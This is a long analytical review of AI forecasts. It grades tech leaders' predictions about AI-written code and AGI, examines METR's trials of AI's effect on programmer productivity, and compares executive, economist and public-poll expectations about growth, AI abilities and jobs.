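At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (Intelligibberish, *The Prediction Reckoning*, 2026), which meant by 10 September 2025 at the latest. He said that within a year it might be writing essentially all code. He also said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, so he wasn't predicting that they would lose their jobs within months.

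At that point AI was probably writing well under half of the world's code. Public estimates at major companies were around 25 to 30%, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*. These estimates are rough because companies count AI-written code differently, and some include every autocomplete suggestion a programmer accepts. Still, they would have to be too low by a factor of three for the prediction to be correct. AI Forecast Ledger grades the prediction a miss.

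A year later, in a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September (the news site Infobae described the filing in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). If we count only Anthropic's code, the prediction therefore came true within 18 months, and possibly sooner, since we can't tell from the September figure when Claude first passed 90%.

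Amodei did not limit his prediction to Anthropic. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that the claim "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" once the deadline had passed. The complaint is fair, because most people who heard him would have thought he meant code in general, and that is what a student deciding whether to become a programmer needs to know about. Anthropic's figures are still informative. If the company that makes the tools and knows them best took up to a year longer than predicted, other companies will probably take longer still.

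No one has a reliable count of all the code people and machines write, and even with one, AI's share would depend on how companies were weighted. Suppose AI writes 95% of the code at companies that employ a tenth of all programmers, and 30% everywhere else. If every programmer produces the same amount of code, including code written by AI, AI's overall share is 36.5%. If programmers at the first group of companies each produce ten times as much, AI's share is 64%, even though nothing has changed at the other companies. In the second case, measuring by code gives the heaviest users of AI more weight than averaging across programmers, which would still put AI's share at 36.5%.

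A high share also says little about how much work people have stopped doing. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day and an AI agent adds another 900, AI is writing 90% of the code and the programmer is writing as much as before. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. According to the same filing, its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of that, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed in 2024. Claude's true share may be much higher than 90%, and at 98% the remainder would be slightly less than the 2024 amount. (More code does not mean proportionally more useful software, and measured gains in productivity are far smaller.)

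Programming has the fewest barriers to using AI of the three occupations. A company needs no licence to use AI-written code, automated tests can check much of it immediately, and programmers can usually undo mistakes. Even so, Anthropic still relies on its engineers, who increasingly direct and review work they used to write line by line.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used American payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025. Older developers did not see a similar fall. AI could be part of the explanation, since it is best at the simple tasks that companies give to beginners. But the decline started before AI agents could write much code, and technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Todd notes that, as he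 and most other forecasters had expected, large effects on employment have not appeared in the economy as a whole.

### Predictions of general intelligence

Company heads have also predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something close to it, which would affect nearly all office jobs. The predictions in this table come from Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, AI Forecast Ledger and Intelligibberish.

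| Who and when | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, May 2024 | AGI "next year" | Missed |
| Musk, late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | Depends on the reading |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |
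| Altman, early 2025 | AGI "probably" before the end of President Trump's term | Open until January 2029 |
| Musk, by March 2026 | AGI by the end of 2026 and superintelligence by 2027 | Less than a month left for AGI |

Musk's predictions for AGI, like his predictions for self-driving cars, have each set a deadline about a year away. His current date will almost certainly pass without AGI too, if AGI means matching people across most intellectual work. AI systems can now prove famous theorems, but they still fall short on ordinary office work.

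Altman's prediction about agents is harder to grade. AI Forecast Ledger counts it as a miss, but Altman wrote only that people "may" see the first agents join the workforce, and some companies were using coding agents by the end of 2025. With that wording, almost nothing could have proved him wrong. A strict grader could point out that he also spoke of agents materially changing what companies produce, and there was little sign of that in 2025.

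Amodei's forecast is the most interesting one still open, because it is bold and has a clear deadline. It was well outside mainstream opinion when he made it. Gizmodo contrasted the company heads' views with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which was much more cautious. Events in 2026 have strengthened the evidence for Amodei's forecast, particularly in mathematics and programming. But the forecast covers "almost all things", a much larger set that includes physical work if we take him literally.

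### Are these forecasts a way to raise money?

Intelligibberish, an anonymous website, argues that forecasts like these are marketing. It says each prediction brings headlines and investment that benefit the person who made it, and that nobody holds them to account when the prediction fails.

Musk and Amodei both had a financial incentive to be optimistic. Musk made many of his promises about driving on earnings calls and at investor events, and Tesla's share price depends heavily on expectations for its robotaxis. Amodei was predicting the success of a product his company sells. Wrong predictions also carry little penalty. Tesla investors sued over Musk's statements about self-driving cars, but a judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting the company's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism that no one should take as a promise. Musk has admitted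 that he tends to be a little optimistic about time frames.

Company leaders may have a motive to exaggerate, but that doesn't mean they exaggerated much. Todd compared various groups' forecasts with the progress of the past 18 months or so and found that company leaders were nearly the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who had assumed that events the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have "done pretty well". Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected too little progress. The leaders' forecasts were closer to the truth than those of people with nothing to sell, which suggests that they were more than advertising.

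Todd's finding is a rough summary rather than a score computed from a full list of statements. He also has a small stake in it, since critics accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The finding covers a period when AI progressed unusually fast, which makes optimistic forecasts look more accurate. Even in Todd's account, what the leaders predicted took up to three times as long as they said, and nothing arrived early. We'd expect that pattern from well-informed people who also have a reason to exaggerate.

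Amodei's coding prediction just fits Todd's range if we count only Anthropic's code, because it took at most 18 months instead of six. If we count all code, it has probably still not come true after 21 months. Musk's promises about driving fall well outside the range. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy" within two years, and it has now taken 11, at least 5.5 times as long. Todd's rule describes recent claims about AI models on computers, so it is a poor guide to predictions about cars.

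Money doesn't explain every failed forecast. Hinton was working part-time for Google in 2016, but he had no radiology company to finance, and his deadline was still far too early. He seems to have treated one quickly improving skill as the whole job. Company heads can sincerely make the same mistake. They see unreleased models and know what their staff are working on, so they have better information than outsiders about the next few months, but no special knowledge of how hospitals hire or how city governments regulate taxis.

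Websites that collect failed predictions exaggerate the problem in another way. AI Forecast Ledger says it logs the "loudest" forecasts, and only one of the five it has settled came true. That forecast, of a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and doesn't run an AI company. Five forecasts chosen for their loudness can't give a fair success rate for company heads. Six others are still open, and those with distant dates could not have been settled before the site published its tally.

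In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within one year. That year has passed, and most programmers still have their jobs. Schmidt was right about mathematics, however. According to Todd, he was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid progress in the field, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open mathematical problems.

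## What developers, executives and economists expect of productivity, and what is measured

AI can change productivity, or output per hour of work, without eliminating any jobs. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are easier to check than forecasts about whole occupations, but it is hard to know how long the same work would have taken without AI. Users readily give estimates, but a 2025 experiment by METR showed that these can be very wrong.

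### METR's trial of experienced programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

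Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task, and when they could, they were free to choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

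They had to define each task before the draw. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code or the number of changes, and AI can raise those counts just by writing longer code or splitting up the work. METR measured the change in time instead:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative figure means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time |
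|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

AI made the developers slower, but they finished the trial believing that it had saved them 20% of their time. The economists' and machine-learning experts' forecasts were off by nearly 60 percentage points, even though they had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn at least $50 for an accurate forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it may have been small, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the saving the developers believed they had made.

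The developers' mistake was specifically about AI, not about estimating in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a good idea of which tasks would take a long time.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. In screen recordings, they spent less time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI, but they spent that time instead on writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them.

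Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but developers with experience of it slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours. Some developers said the work took less effort with AI, which might explain why it felt faster, though the evidence on this was unclear.

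The result doesn't apply to all programming. Someone starting a new project, or working on unfamiliar code, has less knowledge to rely on, and AI could help them much more. Experiments with artificial tasks had found large time savings, including 56% for building a simple web server. Becker and colleagues also warned that better models might soon speed up even the developers they had studied.

### The follow-up, and why it became hard to run

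METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (a speedup of about 1.2x), with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time (about 1.04x), with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but the estimate for the returning developers had moved from a clear slowdown to a probable gain.

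METR thinks both figures are probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each, saving about 22% of the total time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving. The bias in METR's trial was milder than this, because most developers and most tasks were not affected. But the bias grows as AI improves, so this kind of trial becomes less informative as the effect it is meant to detect gets larger.

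METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

Later estimates avoid some of these problems but measure different things. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, METR gave participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But this was a pilot with one task, so it shows only how much more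 one model helped than the other on that task, and an easily measured task like this one probably suits AI.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect of coding agents from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, they added eight times as much per day as in 2021 to 2024. If that code was as good and as concise as before, as he assumed, every economic model he tried implied that the agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption is a large one, because Anthropic's figure for the next quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Even allowing for the different baseline, useful work is unlikely to have grown nearly that much in three months.

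The slowdown measured in 2025 therefore no longer describes how AI affects programmers. No equally good measurement has replaced it, because none of the later studies compares working with the models of late 2026 to working without AI.

### What executives and employees expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest figures for whole companies in *Firm Data on AI*. With help from central banks, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the companies used AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on the number of employees.

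The executives expected the next three years to be different. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. These forecasts are consistent with each other, since 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer people is a gain of about 1.5% per person. The American executives expected a larger productivity gain, 2.25%.

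A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year. That is sizeable for economies whose productivity has long grown slowly, but far smaller than the gains individual users report. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their output in that time, they would gain the equivalent of 1.5 hours, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week.

Employees expected AI to *raise* employment at their companies by 0.5%, which is 1.2 percentage points above the executives' forecast. The comparison is inexact because all the employees were American, while the executives came from four countries. The executives' forecast probably deserves more weight, since they decide how many people to hire and were partly describing their own plans. But plans can change, and executives who have seen no effect so far have little experience to base a forecast on.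 Neither forecast can be checked until about the end of 2028.

Individual gains can also disappear inside a company. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more with AI, but time spent reviewing colleagues' code, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than their output. A developer who finishes early but leaves a colleague with extra checking can truthfully report saving time, even if the team saves none.

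*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), another survey of American executives, found more optimism about the present. The executives reported productivity gains from AI, mainly through new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. The gains the researchers could measure were smaller than the executives perceived.

### What economists forecast for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists, has the most detailed forecasts for the economy as a whole. The study surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In all five groups, the median respondent expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term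 and 1.7% over the long term. Growing at 2.5% instead of 2.0% for ten years would make the economy about 5% larger.

The respondents expected ordinary growth even though they did not think AI would stall. The study used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, similar to those of the institute's standing panel. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a skilled person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%. Karger and colleagues asked for each person's own probability, so this figure avoids the problem that caused the dispute over the panel's vote shares.

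The economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI progress was rapid, and all the experts together expected about 4%. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be big changes, though the United States had similar growth after the Second World War. The economists' reasons for not expecting more were slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies.

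They disagreed much more about growth under rapid progress than about growth overall. A person's overall forecast is an average over the scenarios, weighted by probability:

expected growth = p(slow) × g(slow) + p(moderate) × g(moderate) + p(rapid) × g(rapid)

where *p* is the probability of a scenario and *g* is growth if it happens. Two economists can differ in either. Say both expect growth of 2% without rapid progress and 3.5% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their forecasts are 2.15% and 2.6%. Now take two who agree that the chance is 25%, but one expects rapid progress to bring growth of 2.5% and the other 8%. Their forecasts are about 2.1% and 3.5%, much further apart.

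The experts in the survey disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected very capable AI to affect the economy differently, and less because they differed over how soon it would exist. News of better AI should therefore do little to bring their forecasts closer together.

Published estimates differ just as widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, one of the lowest figures that Karger and colleagues review. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries where AI affects many jobs, though it uses a broader measure of productivity. According to BMO Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, the Congressional Budget Office assumes about 0.1 points a year. Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 points a year to the growth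 of output per hour, then lowered the estimate a few months later to between 1.0 and 1.2.

### AI's effect on American output so far

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of it went on imports, which don't count towards American output. The rise in AI companies' share prices also made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total effect on output to about 0.6%.

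This estimate covers only demand. Building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction even if nobody does anything useful with the computers, so the 0.6% doesn't measure whether AI makes workers more productive. Furman notes in *What If?* that the model tends to show small responses to any change, so the estimate may also be too low.

Furman left productivity out of the calculation because the signs of an effect were "debatable and not large". In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Feng (2026) reports Furman's earlier rough guess, made in July, that AI might have added half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1% a year over that time, or roughly 14% altogether, so AI would account for a small part of that growth. Furman also guessed that perhaps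 one company in ten had worked out how to gain a lot from AI, while most had barely started and some were losing time on experiments. That fits the executives' answers well.

Other economists see a larger effect. In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued that the productivity take-off was "finally visible", according to Fortune (2026). The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same output, they must have produced more per person. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas at first saw no effect in the national figures, but changed his mind in March after a large upward revision.

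Output per worker can rise for many reasons, however. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI was widely used. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that removes the effects of extra equipment and of working people and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to March 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. A single year's figure is noisy, but a large gain from AI ought to show up in it. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June and still expect large effects later, so their finding is evidence about the timing of AI's effects more than about its eventual importance.

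### How far to trust people's own reports

People mostly overestimate how much AI helps them. The best evidence is still the 2025 trial, where estimates exceeded measurements by about 40 percentage points. It is the only study METR (2026) knows of that collected both from the same people for the same work.

METR later surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the wording. People use AI for extra tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of their data, which might have taken days by hand without being worth that much work.

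Even the lower figures are probably too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value. The respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The respondents and the developers in the trial were different people doing different work, but the recalled gain is close to the one the developers wrongly believed they had.

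Records of actual use can also overstate the gain. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts of seven employees' coding-agent sessions that they had completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without the agent. The researcher treated this as a loose upper limit on the true gain, because it covers only the tasks people chose to give to AI. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged the company's survey of its own staff to be weak evidence, partly because so few people had answered it.

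The size of the 2025 error can't be used to correct today's reports, because it came from 16 people using models that are now far behind the best. Experiments now understate the gain, since the people and tasks that gain most from AI tend to stay out of them. A reasonable guess is that the true gain for programmers in early 2026 was between the 1.2x of METR's returning developers and the 2x at the top of the survey's range.

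People seem to be right when they report that AI helps them more than it used to, even though they overestimate how much it helps. The survey's respondents thought their gain had grown from 1.3x to 2x in a year and expected it to reach 2.5x by March 2027. METR's measured results also improved, from a slowdown in its first trial to a probable speed-up in its second.

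## What the general public expects of AI

Most people are far less familiar with AI than the technical workers METR surveyed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center. About half never used a chatbot, and roughly a quarter used one every day. Public expectations of AI are mixed. In some polls, people give very early dates for human-level AI. But Americans also think that AI is worse than people at everyday tasks, and they tend to give later dates than experts for specific technical milestones.

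### Dates for human-level AI

*High-level machine intelligence* reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI. The survey asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was to exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, defining it as machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median person. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. GovAI also combined the answers using the method AI Impacts had applied to researchers' answers. The public's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, while the researchers' 2016 forecast reached it in 2061.

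Near the end of 2026, AI still doesn't do ordinary office work well enough to meet GovAI's definition. This is only mild evidence against the public's forecast, because an event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time.

A later survey found similarly early dates. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) asked 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 when AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence would emerge. The survey supplemented the Sentience Institute's regular poll on AI, AIMS. Most people expected all three within a few years, which means 2025 to 2028 if "a few" is two to five. The medians exclude people who answered "never", which makes them earlier. The institute ran another wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no newer dates.

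The public members of the standing expert panel look much more cautious. In spring 2026 they didn't expect AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks until 2037, seven years later than the experts did. A machine that was better than the typical person at almost all paid work would have to manage those tasks, so nobody could consistently hold this forecast and expect such a machine sooner.

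The panel's public members are not typical Americans, though. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 42% of them expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When Pew asked nearly the same question in a 2024 poll, 17% of respondents did. Different answer options may account for some of that gap, but the panel probably attracts people who like AI more than most.

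### Definitions, wording and belief

Loose terms explain part of the conflict. Pauketat and her co-authors left AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence undefined to see how people responded to the words themselves. Someone who had just tried ChatGPT in mid-2023 could reasonably have thought it already counted as general intelligence, or soon would.

GovAI defined its term and still got early dates. But its definition was easier to meet than the one AI Impacts gave researchers, which covered every task. Müller and Bostrom's survey is a fairer comparison because its definition was similar to GovAI's. Its median dates were 2040 for all respondents and 2050 for the most-cited AI authors, which puts the public 14 to 24 years early, compared with 35 years using the AI Impacts survey.

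GovAI doubted that definitions mattered much, partly because of a July 2017 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Respondents gave human-level AI a 44% chance of arriving by 2027. GovAI says the pilot used the researchers' definition, but the wording it quotes describes computers that operate "with the intelligence of an average human being". That is an even easier target, so the pilot can't show what people would say about the harder one. Paid volunteers may also be unrepresentative of the public. In 2024 the Sentience Institute put its questions to both a nationally representative sample and people on Prolific, a similar website. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports substantial differences between the two groups.

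The question's format probably doesn't explain the early dates. GovAI asked for probabilities by given years, and among researchers that format produces later dates than asking for the year by which a given probability will be reached. But a person with no idea may well answer "about 50%", and because the first year GovAI asked about was only ten years away, that answer would look like a forecast of human-level machines by 2028. Lack of technical training doesn't explain much either. The 195 respondents with a degree in computing or engineering gave a median of 50% for 2028, close to everyone else's 54%, although they were less confident about 2068 (73% against 88%).

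In one survey the public and AI researchers answered the same question, with the same definition. In May 2024 Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 American adults and 582 researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel from its own point of view. These were the median answers:

| | Public | Researchers |
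|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists now | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |

The public looks no more credulous than the researchers about whether AI will have subjective experience. It gave a median chance of 25% that AI never will, compared with the researchers' 10%. The first date asked about was the present, and people did not simply answer 50%. However, no one can test for subjective experience, and AI researchers have no special expertise in it, so the two groups may agree because both are guessing.

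Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March 2026 and asked how the pace of AI development compared with what they had expected. It was faster than expected for 51%, about as expected for 38%, and slower for only 8%. People remember their old expectations badly and constantly hear that AI is moving fast, but 8% is still far too few if many Americans had expected human-level AI by 2026.

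The early dates therefore seem to be mostly quick answers to an unfamiliar question rather than firm beliefs, and vague or undemanding definitions seem to have made them earlier. A pollster could test this by giving a definition to a random half of the respondents and also asking all of them about a specific milestone.

### What people think AI can do now

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, compares Americans' current views of AI's abilities with their views in 2023. On every task included in both years, Americans still thought AI did worse than people. The share who thought so fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now consider AI about as good as a person, not better. The share who rated AI above people rose only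 for homework help, from 26% to 29%.

These changes are small, given that driverless taxis spread to many American cities during those three years. But most people have never ridden in one, and the taxis work in 15 cities and cannot yet drive everywhere, so the public's view of driving may be out of date but not absurd. People may also be judging AI by whichever product they know. When Gottfried and colleagues asked what technology first came to mind as AI, about three in ten people named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

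Trust is also low. In the Quinnipiac poll, 21% said they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. Only 3% would rely on an AI tool alone to read medical scans, even if it had been proven more accurate than a human, while 81% would want both the tool and a human.

### Jobs

People are much more pessimistic about jobs, and their pessimism has grown since 2024 or 2025 in every poll that repeats the question. From 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. The table compares the share who expected fewer jobs with results from two other polls.

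| Poll | What it asked about | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Number of US jobs, next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University | Number of job opportunities, no date given | 56% (April 2025) | 70% |
| Gallup | Number of US jobs, next 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% |

Pew's paired survey from 2024 is the most direct comparison of the public with experts. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 U.S. adults in August and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts, and 23% thought AI would improve how people do their jobs, compared with 73% of the experts.

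The public expects more job losses overall than the experts do, but not because it thinks AI will be more capable. For truck drivers, 62% of the experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public, and about three-quarters of both groups expected fewer cashiers. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors, though only a minority of either group did. The overall difference may arise because experts who are confident that driverless trucks will work still expect new jobs to appear elsewhere, or because members of the public who doubt the trucks still expect employers to use AI as a reason to hire fewer people.

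The expert figures need some caution because they represent only those who replied, and many people who present at AI conferences make their living from AI. Among the experts who replied, 63% of the men but 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country.

The answers on jobs are weak forecasts because they give a direction but no size. A person who expects AI to remove one job in a thousand would answer "fewer", as would a person who expects it to remove half. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, who expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years, would also be among the 71% who answered "fewer". Large job losses haven't appeared in the economy as a whole, but Pew's question covers the period to 2046, and even then nobody will be able to observe how many jobs there would have been without AI.

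People are also less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. That is less than half the share of adults who expected fewer job opportunities overall.

### Where expectations come from

News about AI seems to affect how people feel about it more than the progress itself does. Since 2021 Pew has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. In November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, 37% were more concerned than excited. In mid-December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, the figure was 38%. By August 2023 it was 52%. Between those last two surveys, GPT-4 came out and open letters about the dangers of AI made headlines. AI has improved greatly since then, but the figure has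 stayed between 50% and 52%. The timing fits a reaction to AI becoming a public issue, but it doesn't show whether people were reacting to the news coverage or to the products being covered.

Many other attitudes hardly moved. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) compared AIMS results from before and after ChatGPT and found significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons. The public members of the expert panel also barely changed their view of AI's long-run impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Expectations about jobs are the exception. The 14-point rise in the Quinnipiac poll over eleven months is too large to be sampling error, but no single release explains it. Pew's June poll came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so it can't show whether those results changed anyone's mind.

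Several company heads have predicted that AI will replace office workers, and these announcements may have influenced the poll figures on jobs. If they did, it wasn't because people trust the companies. Only 27% of Americans trust businesses even somewhat to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup, and YouGov (2026) found in February that most think companies are investing too much in it. People might still believe a warning about job losses from a company they distrust, because it sounds like an admission. Measuring the effect would require an experiment that shows the announcement to a random half of a sample, because trends in national polls can't isolate it.

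There is little evidence that films cause public fears of AI, although they are often blamed for them. In the 2023 AIMS supplement, people who agreed more strongly that reality matches science fiction saw slightly more risk from AI, but they also trusted AI more and felt more positive about it, and those correlations were stronger. People who identified as science-fiction fans also viewed AI more favorably. These correlations don't show how films affect attitudes, because people who already like technology may choose to watch more science fiction.

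People may take a chatbot's fluent writing as a sign of a capable mind. Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book, while most researchers did not think so for any of the abilities listed. Someone who holds the public's view and reads a good book written by AI has reason to think the AI has a mind. But the public respondents gave a median chance of only 5% that any AI system has subjective experience today, and the low trust in AI's answers also suggests that fluent writing has not convinced most users.

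### Use, age and education

Using AI has not made Americans more hopeful about it. *Why are workers resisting AI?* (Sanders, 2026) describes a February Gallup poll in which more employees than before used AI frequently and more feared that technology would replace them. The two increases could be among different people, so the poll doesn't show that using AI causes the fear.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. They were also far more likely to be excited (44% against 12%). Knowing more seems to go with both more concern and more excitement. College graduates differed from other people in a similar way, but by less. They were more often excited (43% against 31%) and concerned (86% against 77%), but about as likely to be surprised by the pace of progress.

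The expectation that AI will reduce jobs has grown most among young adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of people under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while among those aged 65 and over it rose from 58% to 63%. Polls differ on whether the young are now the most pessimistic. Quinnipiac found that they were, with 81% of adults born since 1997 expecting fewer opportunities. CBS News (2026), which polled 2,064 adults in May, found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses and suggested familiarity with AI might be the reason.

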